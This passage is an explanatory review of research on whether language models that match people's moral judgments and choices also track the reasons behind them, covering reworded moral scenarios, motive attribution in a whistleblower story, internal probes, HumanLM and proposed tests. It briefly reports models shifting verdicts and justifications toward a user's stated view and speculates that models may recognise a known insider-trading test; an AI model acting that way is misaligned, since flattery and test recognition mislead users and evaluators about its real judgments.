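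*Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky et al., 2025) combines a psychological theory with machine learning to predict choices between gambles. In one such choice, people can take an 80% chance of 4 points or 3 points for certain. The gamble is worth 3.2 points on average, but many people take the certain 3. According to the theory, called BEAST, people have a rough sense of the averages but also imagine a few possible outcomes, sometimes as if all outcomes were equally likely. Someone who imagines winning 4 points and winning nothing as equally likely will value the gamble at 2 points and refuse it. The researchers gave BEAST's predictions, along with other features based on psychological theory, to a machine learning program, which learned when to correct those predictions.

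The combination won a competition for predicting such choices. On two large datasets, it was more accurate than both neural networks trained on a lot of data and dozens of purely psychological models. It also stayed accurate in experiments unlike those it had learned from, and its corrections helped the researchers improve the theory. So a hypothesis about how people think can improve predictions even when data are plentiful, as Turco and Zuckerman would have expected.

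With gambles, though, researchers can safely assume that people want more points. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, they already know the reward function and only have to learn the planner, so they can call it a mistake when someone refuses the better gamble. They can't make such a safe assumption about what a smoker wants.

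## Do models that match human judgments also match the reasons behind them?

Two people may condemn the same act for different reasons. In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared people's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with those of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a waiter to seriously harming someone. The correlation was 0.95, which encouraged the idea that models could replace human participants in some studies, according to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025).

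A high correlation is easier to reach here than it looks. Schröder and colleagues had people rate 30 of these scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). The average ratings were all either 2.4 and above or −1.9 and below. So a program that gave every good deed a 4 and every bad one a −4 would have correlated with people's average ratings at 0.99, even with no information about why the deeds were good or bad.

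### Shaming and shaving

The team then changed a few letters or words in each scenario to change its meaning. For example, "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "to shave him". They recruited 400 Americans and kept the 374 who passed an attention check. Each person read that any strange sentences were not errors, then rated either the original scenarios or the reworded ones. Four models received the same instructions, plus some example ratings: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, the version of that Llama model trained on psychology experiments.

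| Change to the scenario | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing the elevator on an elderly neighbor → on an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

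Rewording the scenarios moved people's ratings by 2.20 points on average over all 30, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42 and GPT-3.5's by 0.75. Llama's ratings moved by 1.18 and Centaur's by 1.25, so Centaur's training on millions of human choices made almost no difference. All four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original scenarios, but at between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones.

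Some of the new scenarios make little sense, such as one about someone who "rescued a tree from an injured kitten" and one about someone who offered to help a neighbor paint his dog. People disagreed with one another much more about these than about the originals, so an average rating near zero may just mean that they didn't know how to answer. But the scenario about rightfully convicted prisoners does make sense, and GPT-4o-mini rated it almost the same as the original.

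Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalize to similar wording rather than to similar meaning. This conclusion fits GPT-4o-mini well but fits Llama and Centaur less well, since their ratings changed more than half as much as people's did, though often on different scenarios. All four models are old, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on models from 2026.

### Why did Dr. Bauer report his colleague?

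A model can also judge an act as people do but attribute it to different motives. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, tested this with a story that psychologists had already given to two groups, of 125 and 742 people. A physician, Dr. Schmitt, bills a health insurer for treatments that never took place, and a colleague, Dr. Bauer, finds out. In one version Dr. Bauer tells nobody, and in the other three Dr. Bauer tells the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper.

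Each person read one version and rated Dr. Bauer's character on 16 traits, such as honesty and loyalty. They also rated 12 statements about Dr. Bauer's motives from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Three statements were about duty ("wanted to do the right thing"), three about helping others, three about self-interest and three about hostility ("wanted to humiliate others"). Wu and Dreher gave the same material to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b. Each model answered 200 times for every version of the story, each time as a person with a given age, gender and student status.

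The table shows how much the average ratings changed when Dr. Bauer reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet. The human figures come from the smaller group.

| Rating | People | Lowest and highest change among the models |
|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acted from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanted to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Acted from self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
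| Wanted to harm others | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

Both people and models rated a physician who reported fraud as having a better character and a stronger sense of duty than one who didn't. But people did not think the physician who reported it was any keener to help others, and they were more inclined to suspect a wish to harm. Every model rated that physician's wish to help as stronger. The gap between people and models was widest when the physician went to the newspaper. In that case, people in the smaller group rated the hostile motives at 3.68, while GPT-4o rated them at 1.76. Across the study, the models rated the wish to help 1.13 points higher than people did and the hostile motives 1.07 points lower.

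Perceived hostility was also more weakly related to character ratings in the models than in people. Among people, each extra point of perceived hostility went with a character rating about 0.14 points lower. For the models, the change ranged from a drop of 0.07 to a rise of 0.01, and four of the five differed from people by a statistically significant amount. This is weaker evidence than the difference in averages, because when a model almost never identifies hostility, there is little variation from which to estimate its effect.

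The overall agreement on character was also less impressive in places. Llama's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 in the comparison with the smaller group, but this correlation was calculated from only four versions of the story. Llama rated Dr. Bauer's character almost the same for saying nothing (4.09) as for going to the newspaper (4.08), while people rated it lower for saying nothing (2.70) than for going to the newspaper (3.38).

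Dr. Bauer is fictional and has no real motives, so these results don't show that the models were wrong about Dr. Bauer. People may be too suspicious of whistleblowers. But a company that used such a model to predict how its staff would react to a whistleblower would underestimate how many would suspect a grudge. The study covers only one story, and Wu and Dreher did not preregister their analysis.

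### Is the suspicion hidden or missing?

Developers train chatbots to be polite, so a model might register a hostile motive internally and leave it out of its answer. In a follow-up reported in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) looked inside Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google. They wrote 70 short stories about everyday events, each in four versions that differed only in the sentence giving the person's motive. They used these stories to train a probe for each motive, a simple formula that detects the motive from the numbers inside the model.

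They then gave the model the story of Dr. Bauer and applied the probes at the point where it was about to answer. They compared each reading with the model's average rating,

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{6} k\,p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer $k$. To make the two comparable, they put both on a scale where 1 is the level for the short stories that state the motive and 0 is the level for those that state its opposite. These are the results when Dr. Bauer reports the fraud to the compliance department:

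| Motive | Reading inside the model | Rating it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Helping others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Harming others | 0.10 | −0.02 |

The readings and ratings did not differ significantly for the two unflattering motives, so the researchers found no evidence of hidden suspicion. The flattering motives were much stronger in the ratings than in the readings. The model even rated Dr. Bauer higher on duty than it rated people in the short stories who openly acted from duty. Some of its praise therefore looks more like politeness than a judgment about Dr. Bauer.

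When the researchers added a sentence saying that Dr. Bauer wanted to harm Dr. Schmitt, the probe's hostility reading rose to about 1, so the probe could detect hostility when it was present. But this kind of probe measures only one direction in the model's internal numbers, and the model might represent suspicion in some other way. The researchers also had to use an open model because they can't inspect the internals of most of the strongest models.

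Ratings cover only the motives on the list. In an earlier study with a similar story, 201 people explained in their own words why an insurance employee acted as he or she did after learning that colleagues were misleading customers. Depending on the version of the story, between 8.5% and 16.3% of them mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. Such a motive appeared in at most 1% of Gemma's answers, but when Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, the share rose to between 55% and 93%. So Gemma can attribute malice, but it rarely does so unless the story includes a reason for it. Some people infer malice without being given a reason, perhaps because of their own experience of office work.

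### Changing what matters

If a person and a model judge for the same reasons, their judgments should also change for the same reasons. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would do some good. In one, a gang is holding hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The researchers spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced the strangers with someone close, such as the reader's family.

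Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. The 132 people surveyed on 20 of the dilemmas also became more willing. But their willingness rose most when the victims were close to them (12 points) and least when the benefits were spelled out (8 points), while spelling out the benefits had the largest effect on most models.

Agreement with people on the original dilemmas also did not predict whether a model's judgments would shift like theirs when the dilemmas changed. OpenHermes, a small model, matched people's view on 35% of the original dilemmas, yet its shifts in response to vivid suffering correlated with people's at 0.61. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched people on 50%, but its shifts when the victims became family correlated with people's at 0.09. With 20 dilemmas, even a correlation of 0.4 could be due to chance, so these figures don't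 reliably show which model is most like people.

Shopping allows a more exact version of this test, because economists have a theory of how the weights behind a choice change. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, start from a shopper who values a jar of jam at

$$u = \alpha_Q\,q - \alpha_P\,p$$

where $q$ is its quality, $p$ is its price, and the two $\alpha$s are the weights the shopper gives them. According to the theory, a shopper in an organic farm store thinks of jam as a treat, so quality gets more weight relative to price. In a convenience store, jam is a staple and price matters more.

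Suppose a fancy jar costs \$3 more than a standard one and scores 20 points higher on quality. If a shopper's weights are 0.1 for quality and 1 for price, the extra quality is worth only \$2 to her, so she buys the standard jar. If being in the farm store raises her weight on quality to 0.2, the extra quality is worth \$4, and she buys the fancy one. Another shopper might keep the original weights but value anything fancy at an extra \$2 when she is in a farm store. She would also buy the fancy jar. But if the store also has a fancy jar that scores 40 points higher than the standard one and costs \$7 more, the first shopper will prefer it to the standard jar because the extra quality is worth \$8 to her, while the second will not because she values it at only \$6 more.

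The researchers ran 140,000 trials on 12 models, with products ranging from chef's knives to dish soap. They used five cues to suggest either a treat or a routine purchase, such as whether the buyer paid with a gift card or from a checking account. Like people, every model chose the expensive product more often when the purchase seemed like a treat, and on average the models were more than twice as likely to choose it. But for the ten models whose weights the researchers could estimate, both weights moved as the theory predicts in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue, about the same as the 25% expected if each weight had moved in a random direction.

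All of the models preferred lower prices and better quality throughout, so they were not choosing at random. They seem to have reached the human choice in some other way. However, the researchers relied on the theory and on earlier studies instead of running the same experiment on people. If real shoppers don't shift their weights this neatly either, the comparison makes the models look less like people than they are.

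### Training a model on inferred reasons

If models learn people's words better than their reasons, developers could try training them on the reasons. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HUMANLM*, did this with 216,000 replies from 26,000 people, including comments on news videos, book reviews and Reddit advice on family quarrels. They trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, to describe the state of mind behind a reply under six headings: belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and way of communicating. A second language model scored how well each description fitted the person's actual reply, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring descriptions more likely. To predict a new reply, the trained model, HumanLM, first reasons about the person's state of mind and then writes the reply.

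HumanLM beat the best alternative on all six of its developers' datasets, by 16.3% on average. It gained the most on book reviews (36%) and the least on conversations with chatbots (4%). Scores were low, though, with HumanLM averaging about 13 out of 100. Models that had learned to copy people's exact replies did worst. They picked up people's tone but often took the opposite side of the argument, which is good evidence that a model can learn how someone writes without learning what they think.

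The team also ran a trial with 111 people, who each wrote a response to a Reddit post and then compared it with responses from three models simulating them. They judged HumanLM's response the most similar to their own 41.4% of the time, against 30.6% for the original Qwen model with step-by-step reasoning and 27.9% for a version trained only on whole replies. Three equally good models would each have been picked about a third of the time.

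The method's weakness is that nobody asked the people who wrote its training replies what they believed or valued. Instead, one language model proposed the writer's state of mind and another judged whether it fit the words. Suppose a woman writes "You don't owe your brother anything" under a post about a family loan. HumanLM may infer that she values personal boundaries when she is in fact still angry with her own brother. The judge may agree with HumanLM, because a plausible rationale scores as high as the true reason.

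Wu and colleagues used GPT-5 mini as the judge in training and Claude Haiku 4.5 in testing, so HumanLM can't have succeeded just by learning one judge's quirks. But the two judges may share faults, such as interpreting motives generously, as the models did with Dr. Bauer. In the trial, human judges compared the responses but did not check the inferred beliefs or values. Even by the language model's scoring, the results were mixed. On the Reddit posts, HumanLM matched people's values better than the original Qwen model with reasoning did (46.9 against 40.3), but matched their beliefs slightly worse (26.9 against 29.8).

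### Naming the right considerations

Models do much better when asked which considerations matter. MoReBench is a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas for which philosophers and other experts listed the points a good analysis should make. When strong models analyze these dilemmas freely, they make about 60% to 75% of the points. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that this score underestimates the models, because a good analysis need not mention every point.

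Zhu and Lazar had the models write the list of criteria, as the human experts had done. On 100 dilemmas, the lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 contained between 84% and 89% of the experts' points. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the experts' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule that a criterion should apply to most good answers. When they had these criteria rewritten to be more general, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

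This is fairly strong evidence that current models know the considerations people bring to moral problems, but it may be little help in judging how well they use them. Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny model, captured 81% of the experts' points, and Llama 3.1 8B captured 86%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either these considerations are easy to learn or a long list catches most of them. But Llama 3.1 8B also rated Dr. Bauer's character the same for keeping quiet about fraud as for exposing it in a newspaper. Zhu and Lazar say their results do not settle whether models make their judgments for the right sort of reasons.

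### Naming a belief and using it

The same gap can appear with beliefs. Suppose Anna thinks the bakery closes at six, but today it closes at five. We can ask a model when Anna thinks the bakery closes, or whether she will still be at home at a quarter past five. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) calls the ability to answer the first question explicit theory of mind and the second applied theory of mind. Some people with certain clinical conditions can do the first but have trouble with the second, so being able to name someone's beliefs does not guarantee being able to use them.

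In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), researchers told GPT-4o-mini what the characters in a simulated everyday situation believed, then had it choose what to do. The model did not use the beliefs consistently. It also did about equally well with simple beliefs ("Anna thinks the bakery is open") and nested ones ("Ben thinks that Anna thinks the bakery is open"), although nested beliefs should be harder for anyone who is working them out. The researchers concluded that the model was not attributing beliefs at all. That conclusion seems too strong for a test of one small model, and the result is weak evidence about current ones.

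Gemma's response to the grudge is a more recent sign that a model can use a reason someone gives it. But Gemma was explaining something the employee had already done, which is easier than predicting it. Hempel and Oppenheim's observer of the bombed town could also have explained either outcome.

### How much depends on the age of the models?

The worst failures come from the oldest models. Newer ones seem steadier, at least when the meaning stays the same. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten dilemmas, each worded in two ways. Every model gave the same verdict on both wordings in at least nine cases out of ten. But unlike the shaving test, Madur's test doesn't check whether models notice when a small change in wording changes the meaning, so a model that ignored half of what it read could still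 do very well.

Madur also asked the models to name the ethical theory behind each verdict, such as utilitarianism. Turning on a model's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before answering, changed the verdict on 1% to 9% of 100 dilemmas but changed the theory on 9% to 19%. The models may be choosing a theory to fit a verdict they would have reached anyway. However, they had six theories to choose from and only two verdicts, and the theories also varied more than the verdicts when Madur repeated the same question.

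Good behavior on a well-known test can be hard to interpret too. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reworded a published scenario in which a model has the chance to trade on inside information. Mistral Small 3.2's rate of violations varied by 71 percentage points depending on the wording. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never traded on inside information in 27,000 trials. They may have a firm disposition against insider trading, or their developers may have trained them to recognize this scenario.

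The difference between how models and people judge motives has lasted longer. In October 2026, Wu and Shi gave the story of Dr. Bauer to Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. When Dr. Bauer reported the fraud, all four rated the wish to help 0.59 to 1.59 points higher than people did. They rated self-interest 0.10 to 1.46 points lower and hostility 0.08 to 1.71 points lower. Better reading alone evidently does not make more capable models rate motives as suspiciously as people do.

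These results give good reason not to assume that models that agree with people about right and wrong also agree about the reasons, even for the newest models. They are only weak evidence that current models can't distinguish "shaming" from "shaving". They also don't establish whether models are worse than people at recognizing someone's real reasons, because nearly all of these studies use people's opinions as the standard, and nobody knows whether those opinions were right.

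## What experiments could tell a model of reasons from a model of behavior?

Counting how often a model predicts people correctly barely distinguishes one that has learned their reasons from one that has learned only their habits. Suppose that two such models are each right about 90% of ordinary cases. They differ in *separating cases*, where people's reasons and their usual behavior lead to different predictions, as on the day Ryle's golfer plays a match instead of practicing. In those cases the model of reasons is still right 90% of the time, while the model of habits is right only 50% of the time. If separating cases make up 2% of the test, the overall scores are

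$$0.98 \times 0.90 + 0.02 \times 0.90 = 90.0\%, \qquad 0.98 \times 0.90 + 0.02 \times 0.50 = 89.2\%$$

With 1,000 test cases, each score has a margin of error of nearly two percentage points, so a gap of 0.8 points is easy to miss. The model of habits would even score higher, at 90.2%, if it were right about 91% of ordinary cases. But on a test of 100 separating cases, the model of reasons would get about 90 right and the model of habits about 50.

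Researchers can therefore learn more from a few well-chosen cases than from a large random sample. Choosing the cases takes some interpretation, because a researcher needs at least two ideas about why people act as they do before she can look for a case where the ideas predict different behavior.

### Predicting, rationalizing and explaining

Suppose a woman turns down a coin toss that would win her \$11 or lose her \$10. A model *predicts* her decision if it gives her refusal a high probability. It *generates a rationale* if it adds a plausible reason, such as that she hates losing money. It *explains* her decision only if there is good evidence that its account matches what led her to refuse. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, draws this distinction and argues that most of the evidence about language models shows only that they predict decisions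 and generate rationales. A system could guess her choice from statistics and then write a reason to go with it.

Wang sets four requirements for anyone who says that a model explains decisions:

- They must say what the explanation is about, such as how much the woman minds losses, which rule she follows or which numbers she looked at.
- They must rule out weaker systems that could have produced the same result. One such system writes a reason after being given the choice, another repeats textbook psychology, and a third has learned to write whatever a judge finds most plausible.
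- Their evidence must suit the explanation. Eye movements may show what she paid attention to, but they would be no use in a study of old policy decisions.
- They must limit the claim to the task, the people and the kind of explanation they tested.

In the coin toss, the woman may dislike losses or any risk. Wang suggests separating the two by changing what counts as a loss. For example, an experimenter could offer her \$10 for certain or a coin toss for \$21 or nothing. This adds \$10 to every outcome of the first offer, so she can no longer lose money. She should take the toss, which is worth \$10.50 on average, if she minds only losses, and the certain \$10 if she dislikes risk. A model that has identified her reason should be able to predict which she will choose.

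This is a stricter standard than most of the field uses. HumanLM, which was trained to produce descriptions of people's states of mind that another language model rated highly, would have trouble meeting the second requirement. One could object that it is unfair to expect more of a machine than of people, whose own explanations are often unreliable. Wang replies that psychologists don't simply take people's word for their reasons either.

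### Who knows the right answer?

Researchers can't check a model's account of someone's reasons just by asking the person. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe an experiment presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

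In an older experiment, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. After they had been stuck for several minutes, he casually set one cord swinging. Most then solved the problem within 45 seconds by tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third said that seeing the cord swing had helped. Some had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which was a useless hint, and all of them credited that hint.

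Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people don't observe the causes of their choices. They thought people work out a plausible cause from theories they share with everyone around them. In one of their studies, students read part of a novel in which a baby drowns. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moved the students were, but 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the effect. Students who first read the excerpt without the description predicted almost the same effect as those readers reported.

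This is a serious problem for testing language models. A model can learn these shared theories from text, so it could match people's reports about themselves very closely and be wrong for the same reason they are.

However, Nisbett and Wilson admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong (though their own predictions were no better). They also held that people report accurately when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. The stockings are an extreme case, because nobody can give a good reason for preferring one of four identical pairs.

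Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving reasons that could not be true. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed participants the photograph they had not chosen and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% including those they mentioned afterwards. They gave reasons for the swapped faces with as much confidence, detail and emotion as for the faces they had really chosen. Some people who had picked a blonde and were handed a brunette said they had chosen her for her dark hair. The researchers called this "choice blindness".

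Little depended on these choices, and people may know their reasons better when they choose a job or a spouse. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* extends the method to money, and reports that in earlier studies many people missed the swaps even after researchers accounted for attention and engagement. People who miss a swap may still have had a reason for their original choice. Some of Johansson's participants gave reasons that fit only the face they had first chosen, such as praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding. The experiment shows that a confident and detailed reason can be false, but it does not show that most reasons are false.

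Psychologists still disagree about how widely these results apply. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* (Hurlburt, 1990) treats the dispute between Nisbett and Wilson and their critics Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon as typical of the polarized positions on introspection. Ericsson and Simon thought that people's reports of their thinking can be good evidence, depending on how researchers obtain them. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) observed that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, yet no research program was continuing its work.

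*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence against the pessimists. In two of its studies, people made 100 choices between homes to rent, which differed in nine respects, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given to each. The researchers separately used the choices to estimate the weights. The average correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in the other, and it was 0.57 in a similar study about movies. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

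To test whether people were just inferring their weights from their own choices, the researchers had other participants try it. Each observer saw all of one person's choices and was paid more for describing that person's weights accurately. The people who made the choices were still more accurate than the observers, by 0.17 on the same measure for homes and 0.25 for movies. This is good evidence that people know something about their own choices that outsiders don't. The people who made the choices were much less accurate about how they had combined the weights. Only 35% to 47% correctly named their whole method, such as looking at just one feature, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

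The conditions were favorable, since participants had a list of everything that could matter and had been told to pay attention to how they chose. The weights are also rather shallow reasons. A man may correctly report that he cared most about size without mentioning that he wants room for his mother. But for simple choices, the method lets researchers check a model's answers by testing it on people whose reports and choices agree. For harder questions, they can use artificial people whose motives they have programmed, as Shah and colleagues did with their maze characters. They can also change something in a real person's situation and see what the person does.

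### Two donors

Ruth and Martin are two fictional donors who have each given \$50 to a food bank every December for ten years. The food bank prints donors' names in its newsletter. Ruth gives because she thinks she ought to, and Martin gives mainly because he likes people to know he is generous. Doing her duty is worth \$70 to Ruth, and seeing her name in print is worth \$10. For Martin, duty is worth \$10 and seeing his name in print is worth \$70. Each gives if the gift is worth more to them than the \$50 it costs.

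| Situation | Ruth | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| The food bank needs money and prints names | \$80, gives | \$80, gives |
| The food bank needs money but makes gifts anonymous | \$70, gives | \$10, stops |
| The food bank prints names but has all the money it can use | \$10, stops | \$70, gives |

A model that has seen only the two donors' records must make the same prediction for both, because the records are identical. It can be right about both as long as nothing changes, but it will be wrong about one of them in each of the other rows. With equal numbers of donors like Ruth and donors like Martin, it would score 50% on those rows.

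A model can do better only if it has other evidence. Ruth might once have written that the food bank fed her family when her father lost his job, while Martin might have written twice to ask for his name in larger type. A model of reasons could use these letters to predict what each will do when gifts become anonymous. But a model of behavior could also predict this correctly if it had learned from thousands of other donors that people who write about type size tend to stop giving when their names are no longer printed.

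The third row is a harder test. If the weaker system has learned only that donors like Martin are unreliable, it will predict that he stops there too, but he is the one who continues. The system could still pass if it had learned from many records of food banks that didn't need money, so the best test is a change for which nobody has records.

We should test the models against what the donors do rather than how they explain it. Nisbett and Wilson discuss experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley in which people overheard someone who seemed to be having a seizure. The more people who could hear it, the less likely each was to help. Participants insisted that the others had not influenced them, no matter how the researchers asked. Martin could likewise be sincere in saying that he would give to the food bank whether or not anyone knew, and still be wrong.

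Even the donors' behavior needs careful interpretation. Ruth might stop giving when gifts become anonymous because she had hoped her name would encourage her neighbors to give. Martin might continue because he likes to think of himself as generous. A third donor, for whom duty and reputation are each worth \$60, would give in all three situations, so the test could not show which motive he acted on, as with Davidson's poisoner. A complete record of giving would still not settle what Martin values, because behavior alone can't rule out rival accounts of his values.

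### Changing the reason but not the act

Instead of waiting for a food bank to change its policy, researchers can write two stories in which a person does the same thing for different reasons, and see whether a model explains the action differently. Wu and Shi ran such a test with a story about an insurance employee who reported his colleagues. When they added a sentence giving him a grudge against those colleagues, the model began to mention hostile motives in most of its answers. To check that it wasn't reacting to just any extra sentence, they also tried one of the same length about the employee moving an armchair in his apartment, and at most 7% of the answers mentioned hostile motives.

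Passing this test shows that a model's account depends on the reason and not only on the act. But a system could pass by associating the word "grudge" with revenge, whether or not the grudge had anything to do with the report. A stricter version would include a grudge that could not have mattered, such as one against someone in another city.

Wu and Shi's results also suggest that a model's answer can change without a matching change inside the model. When they added that Dr. Bauer was competing with Dr. Schmitt for a job, the model's rating of Dr. Bauer's self-interest rose by 0.50 on their scale, where 1 is the level for stories that state the motive. The probe's reading of self-interest inside the model rose by only 0.03, although the uncertainty allowed for a rise of 0.32.

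In 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities proposed in *Nature* to test moral competence in much the same way. They distinguish it from moral performance, according to UAB Reporter (2026), the magazine of a university where one of them teaches. A model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, and it is competent if it gives them because of morally relevant considerations. A model that advises on organ transplants, for example, might perform well on published cases because it was trained on them and the experts' commentary.

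They propose writing new questions that a model can't have seen, then varying some details that should matter and others that should not. For example, lying to your wife is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Testers should also change the wording and format, since models have given opposite answers to the same question when they had to write a short reply instead of picking an option. The researchers add that moral norms differ between cultures, so different cultures may need different tests.

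*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke et al., 2026) reports a test along these lines, using 48,000 simulated conversations in which a user asks for advice about one of 200 dilemmas and raises a point on each side. The four models tested, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, ignored irrelevant remarks, such as comments about the weather. But reversing the order of the two points changed 13% to 22% of their judgments, depending on the model, and raising the points in separate messages instead of together changed 10% to 24%. The models also moved toward whatever view the user expressed, by up to 6.5% on average, and adjusted their justifications to match.

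Tennant and colleagues compare this to a model that gives 4 as the answer to 3 + 1 but 5 as the answer to 1 + 3. The comparison is a little harsh, because reasonable people disagree on these dilemmas, so a small influence can change the answer. Position also swayed the people in the stocking survey, and we don't conclude that people never act for reasons. The changed justifications are more worrying, because if a model would have produced an equally good argument for the opposite view, its argument is poor evidence of why it gave its answer.

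Consistency alone is not enough either, since a system that gave every dilemma the same answer would pass every test that changes only irrelevant details. Tennant and colleagues therefore also added points that *should* matter. For instance, if a model advised a hotel guest to expose the hotel's unethical practices, the guest might reply that she had no WiFi and was leaving in two hours.

Most tests also make it too easy to see which facts matter. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that existing tests usually pick out the relevant facts in advance, concentrate on the verdict and rarely check whether a model notices that it needs more information. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the subject in *Beyond Verdicts*, and they call for tests that include unfiltered information and score the reasoning as well as the verdict. In the donor example,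 the model would get ten years of correspondence, most of it about parking and tax receipts, instead of being told that Martin cares about his reputation.

### A practice nobody has seen before

A model's training data may include so much about charity that the model can answer questions about Ruth and Martin from memory. Researchers could avoid this by inventing a practice, as in the following hypothetical example.

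Researchers give a model a dozen cases of *corring*, a custom on an imaginary island in which a neighbor leaves a tool at night on the doorstep of a family that has lost its boat. The model also reads what the islanders said about them, but nobody states the custom's purpose, which is to comfort the family without putting it in anyone's debt. The researchers then ask whether two new cases count as *corring*. In one, a man leaves a hammer on the doorstep at night with his name carved into the handle, and in the other, a woman drops a coil of rope through the window at noon while the family is out. A model that judges by resemblance to the earlier cases will probably accept the hammer and reject the rope, while one that has learned the purpose will do the opposite, because the family knows whom to thank for the hammer but not for the rope.

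Passing the test would show that a model can work out the point of a practice from examples and apply it to cases that look different. Winch and McDowell expected something close to this of anyone who understands a practice. But a weaker system could pass by treating corring as ordinary anonymous charity. The researchers could catch such a system by adding that the islanders think it rude to leave a tool the family needs, because this shows that someone has been prying into its troubles. In ordinary charity, exactly what the family needs would be the natural thing to leave.

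The inventors of a practice can decide what counts as correct, but they may overestimate how clear their examples are. They should use the same examples to teach corring to several people, then keep only the test cases on which those people agree.

The benchmark *MORU* partly resembles this test. Its 201 scenarios, 67 in each of three languages, cover questions such as what a researcher owes to alien organisms in the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa. But they test whether a model can apply familiar moral ideas to unfamiliar beings, which does not require learning a new practice.

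### Do people recognize themselves?

Taylor compared understanding a person to a conversation, which suggests showing people a model's account of them and letting them object. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) did this with 20 people who had exchanged messages with a chatbot for a month. In a two-hour interview, each participant saw which topics the system had picked out as important to them, read answers it had written in their place, and heard its reasons for attributing certain values to them. By the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values.

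That is a surprisingly good result for casual chat, but people also recognize themselves in generic descriptions such as horoscopes. A system that told everyone "you value your independence but care deeply about a few close friends" might do well without knowing anything about them. In Yun's study, answers based on a participant's chats got an average rating of 4.83, while those based only on a survey of their values got 4.62, so a month of conversation seems to have added little that participants could notice. Compared with participants' own survey answers, the system also overestimated how much they valued making their own decisions and underestimated how much they valued tradition, errors they could easily have found flattering.

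Choice blindness is an even bigger problem for this test, because people who defend a choice they didn't make may also accept a false account of their motives. Researchers could show each participant two accounts, one about them and one about someone else, and ask which is theirs. A correct answer would rule out an account so general that it fits anyone. But a participant might recognize his account only because it mentions his guitar, so researchers should remove such details first.

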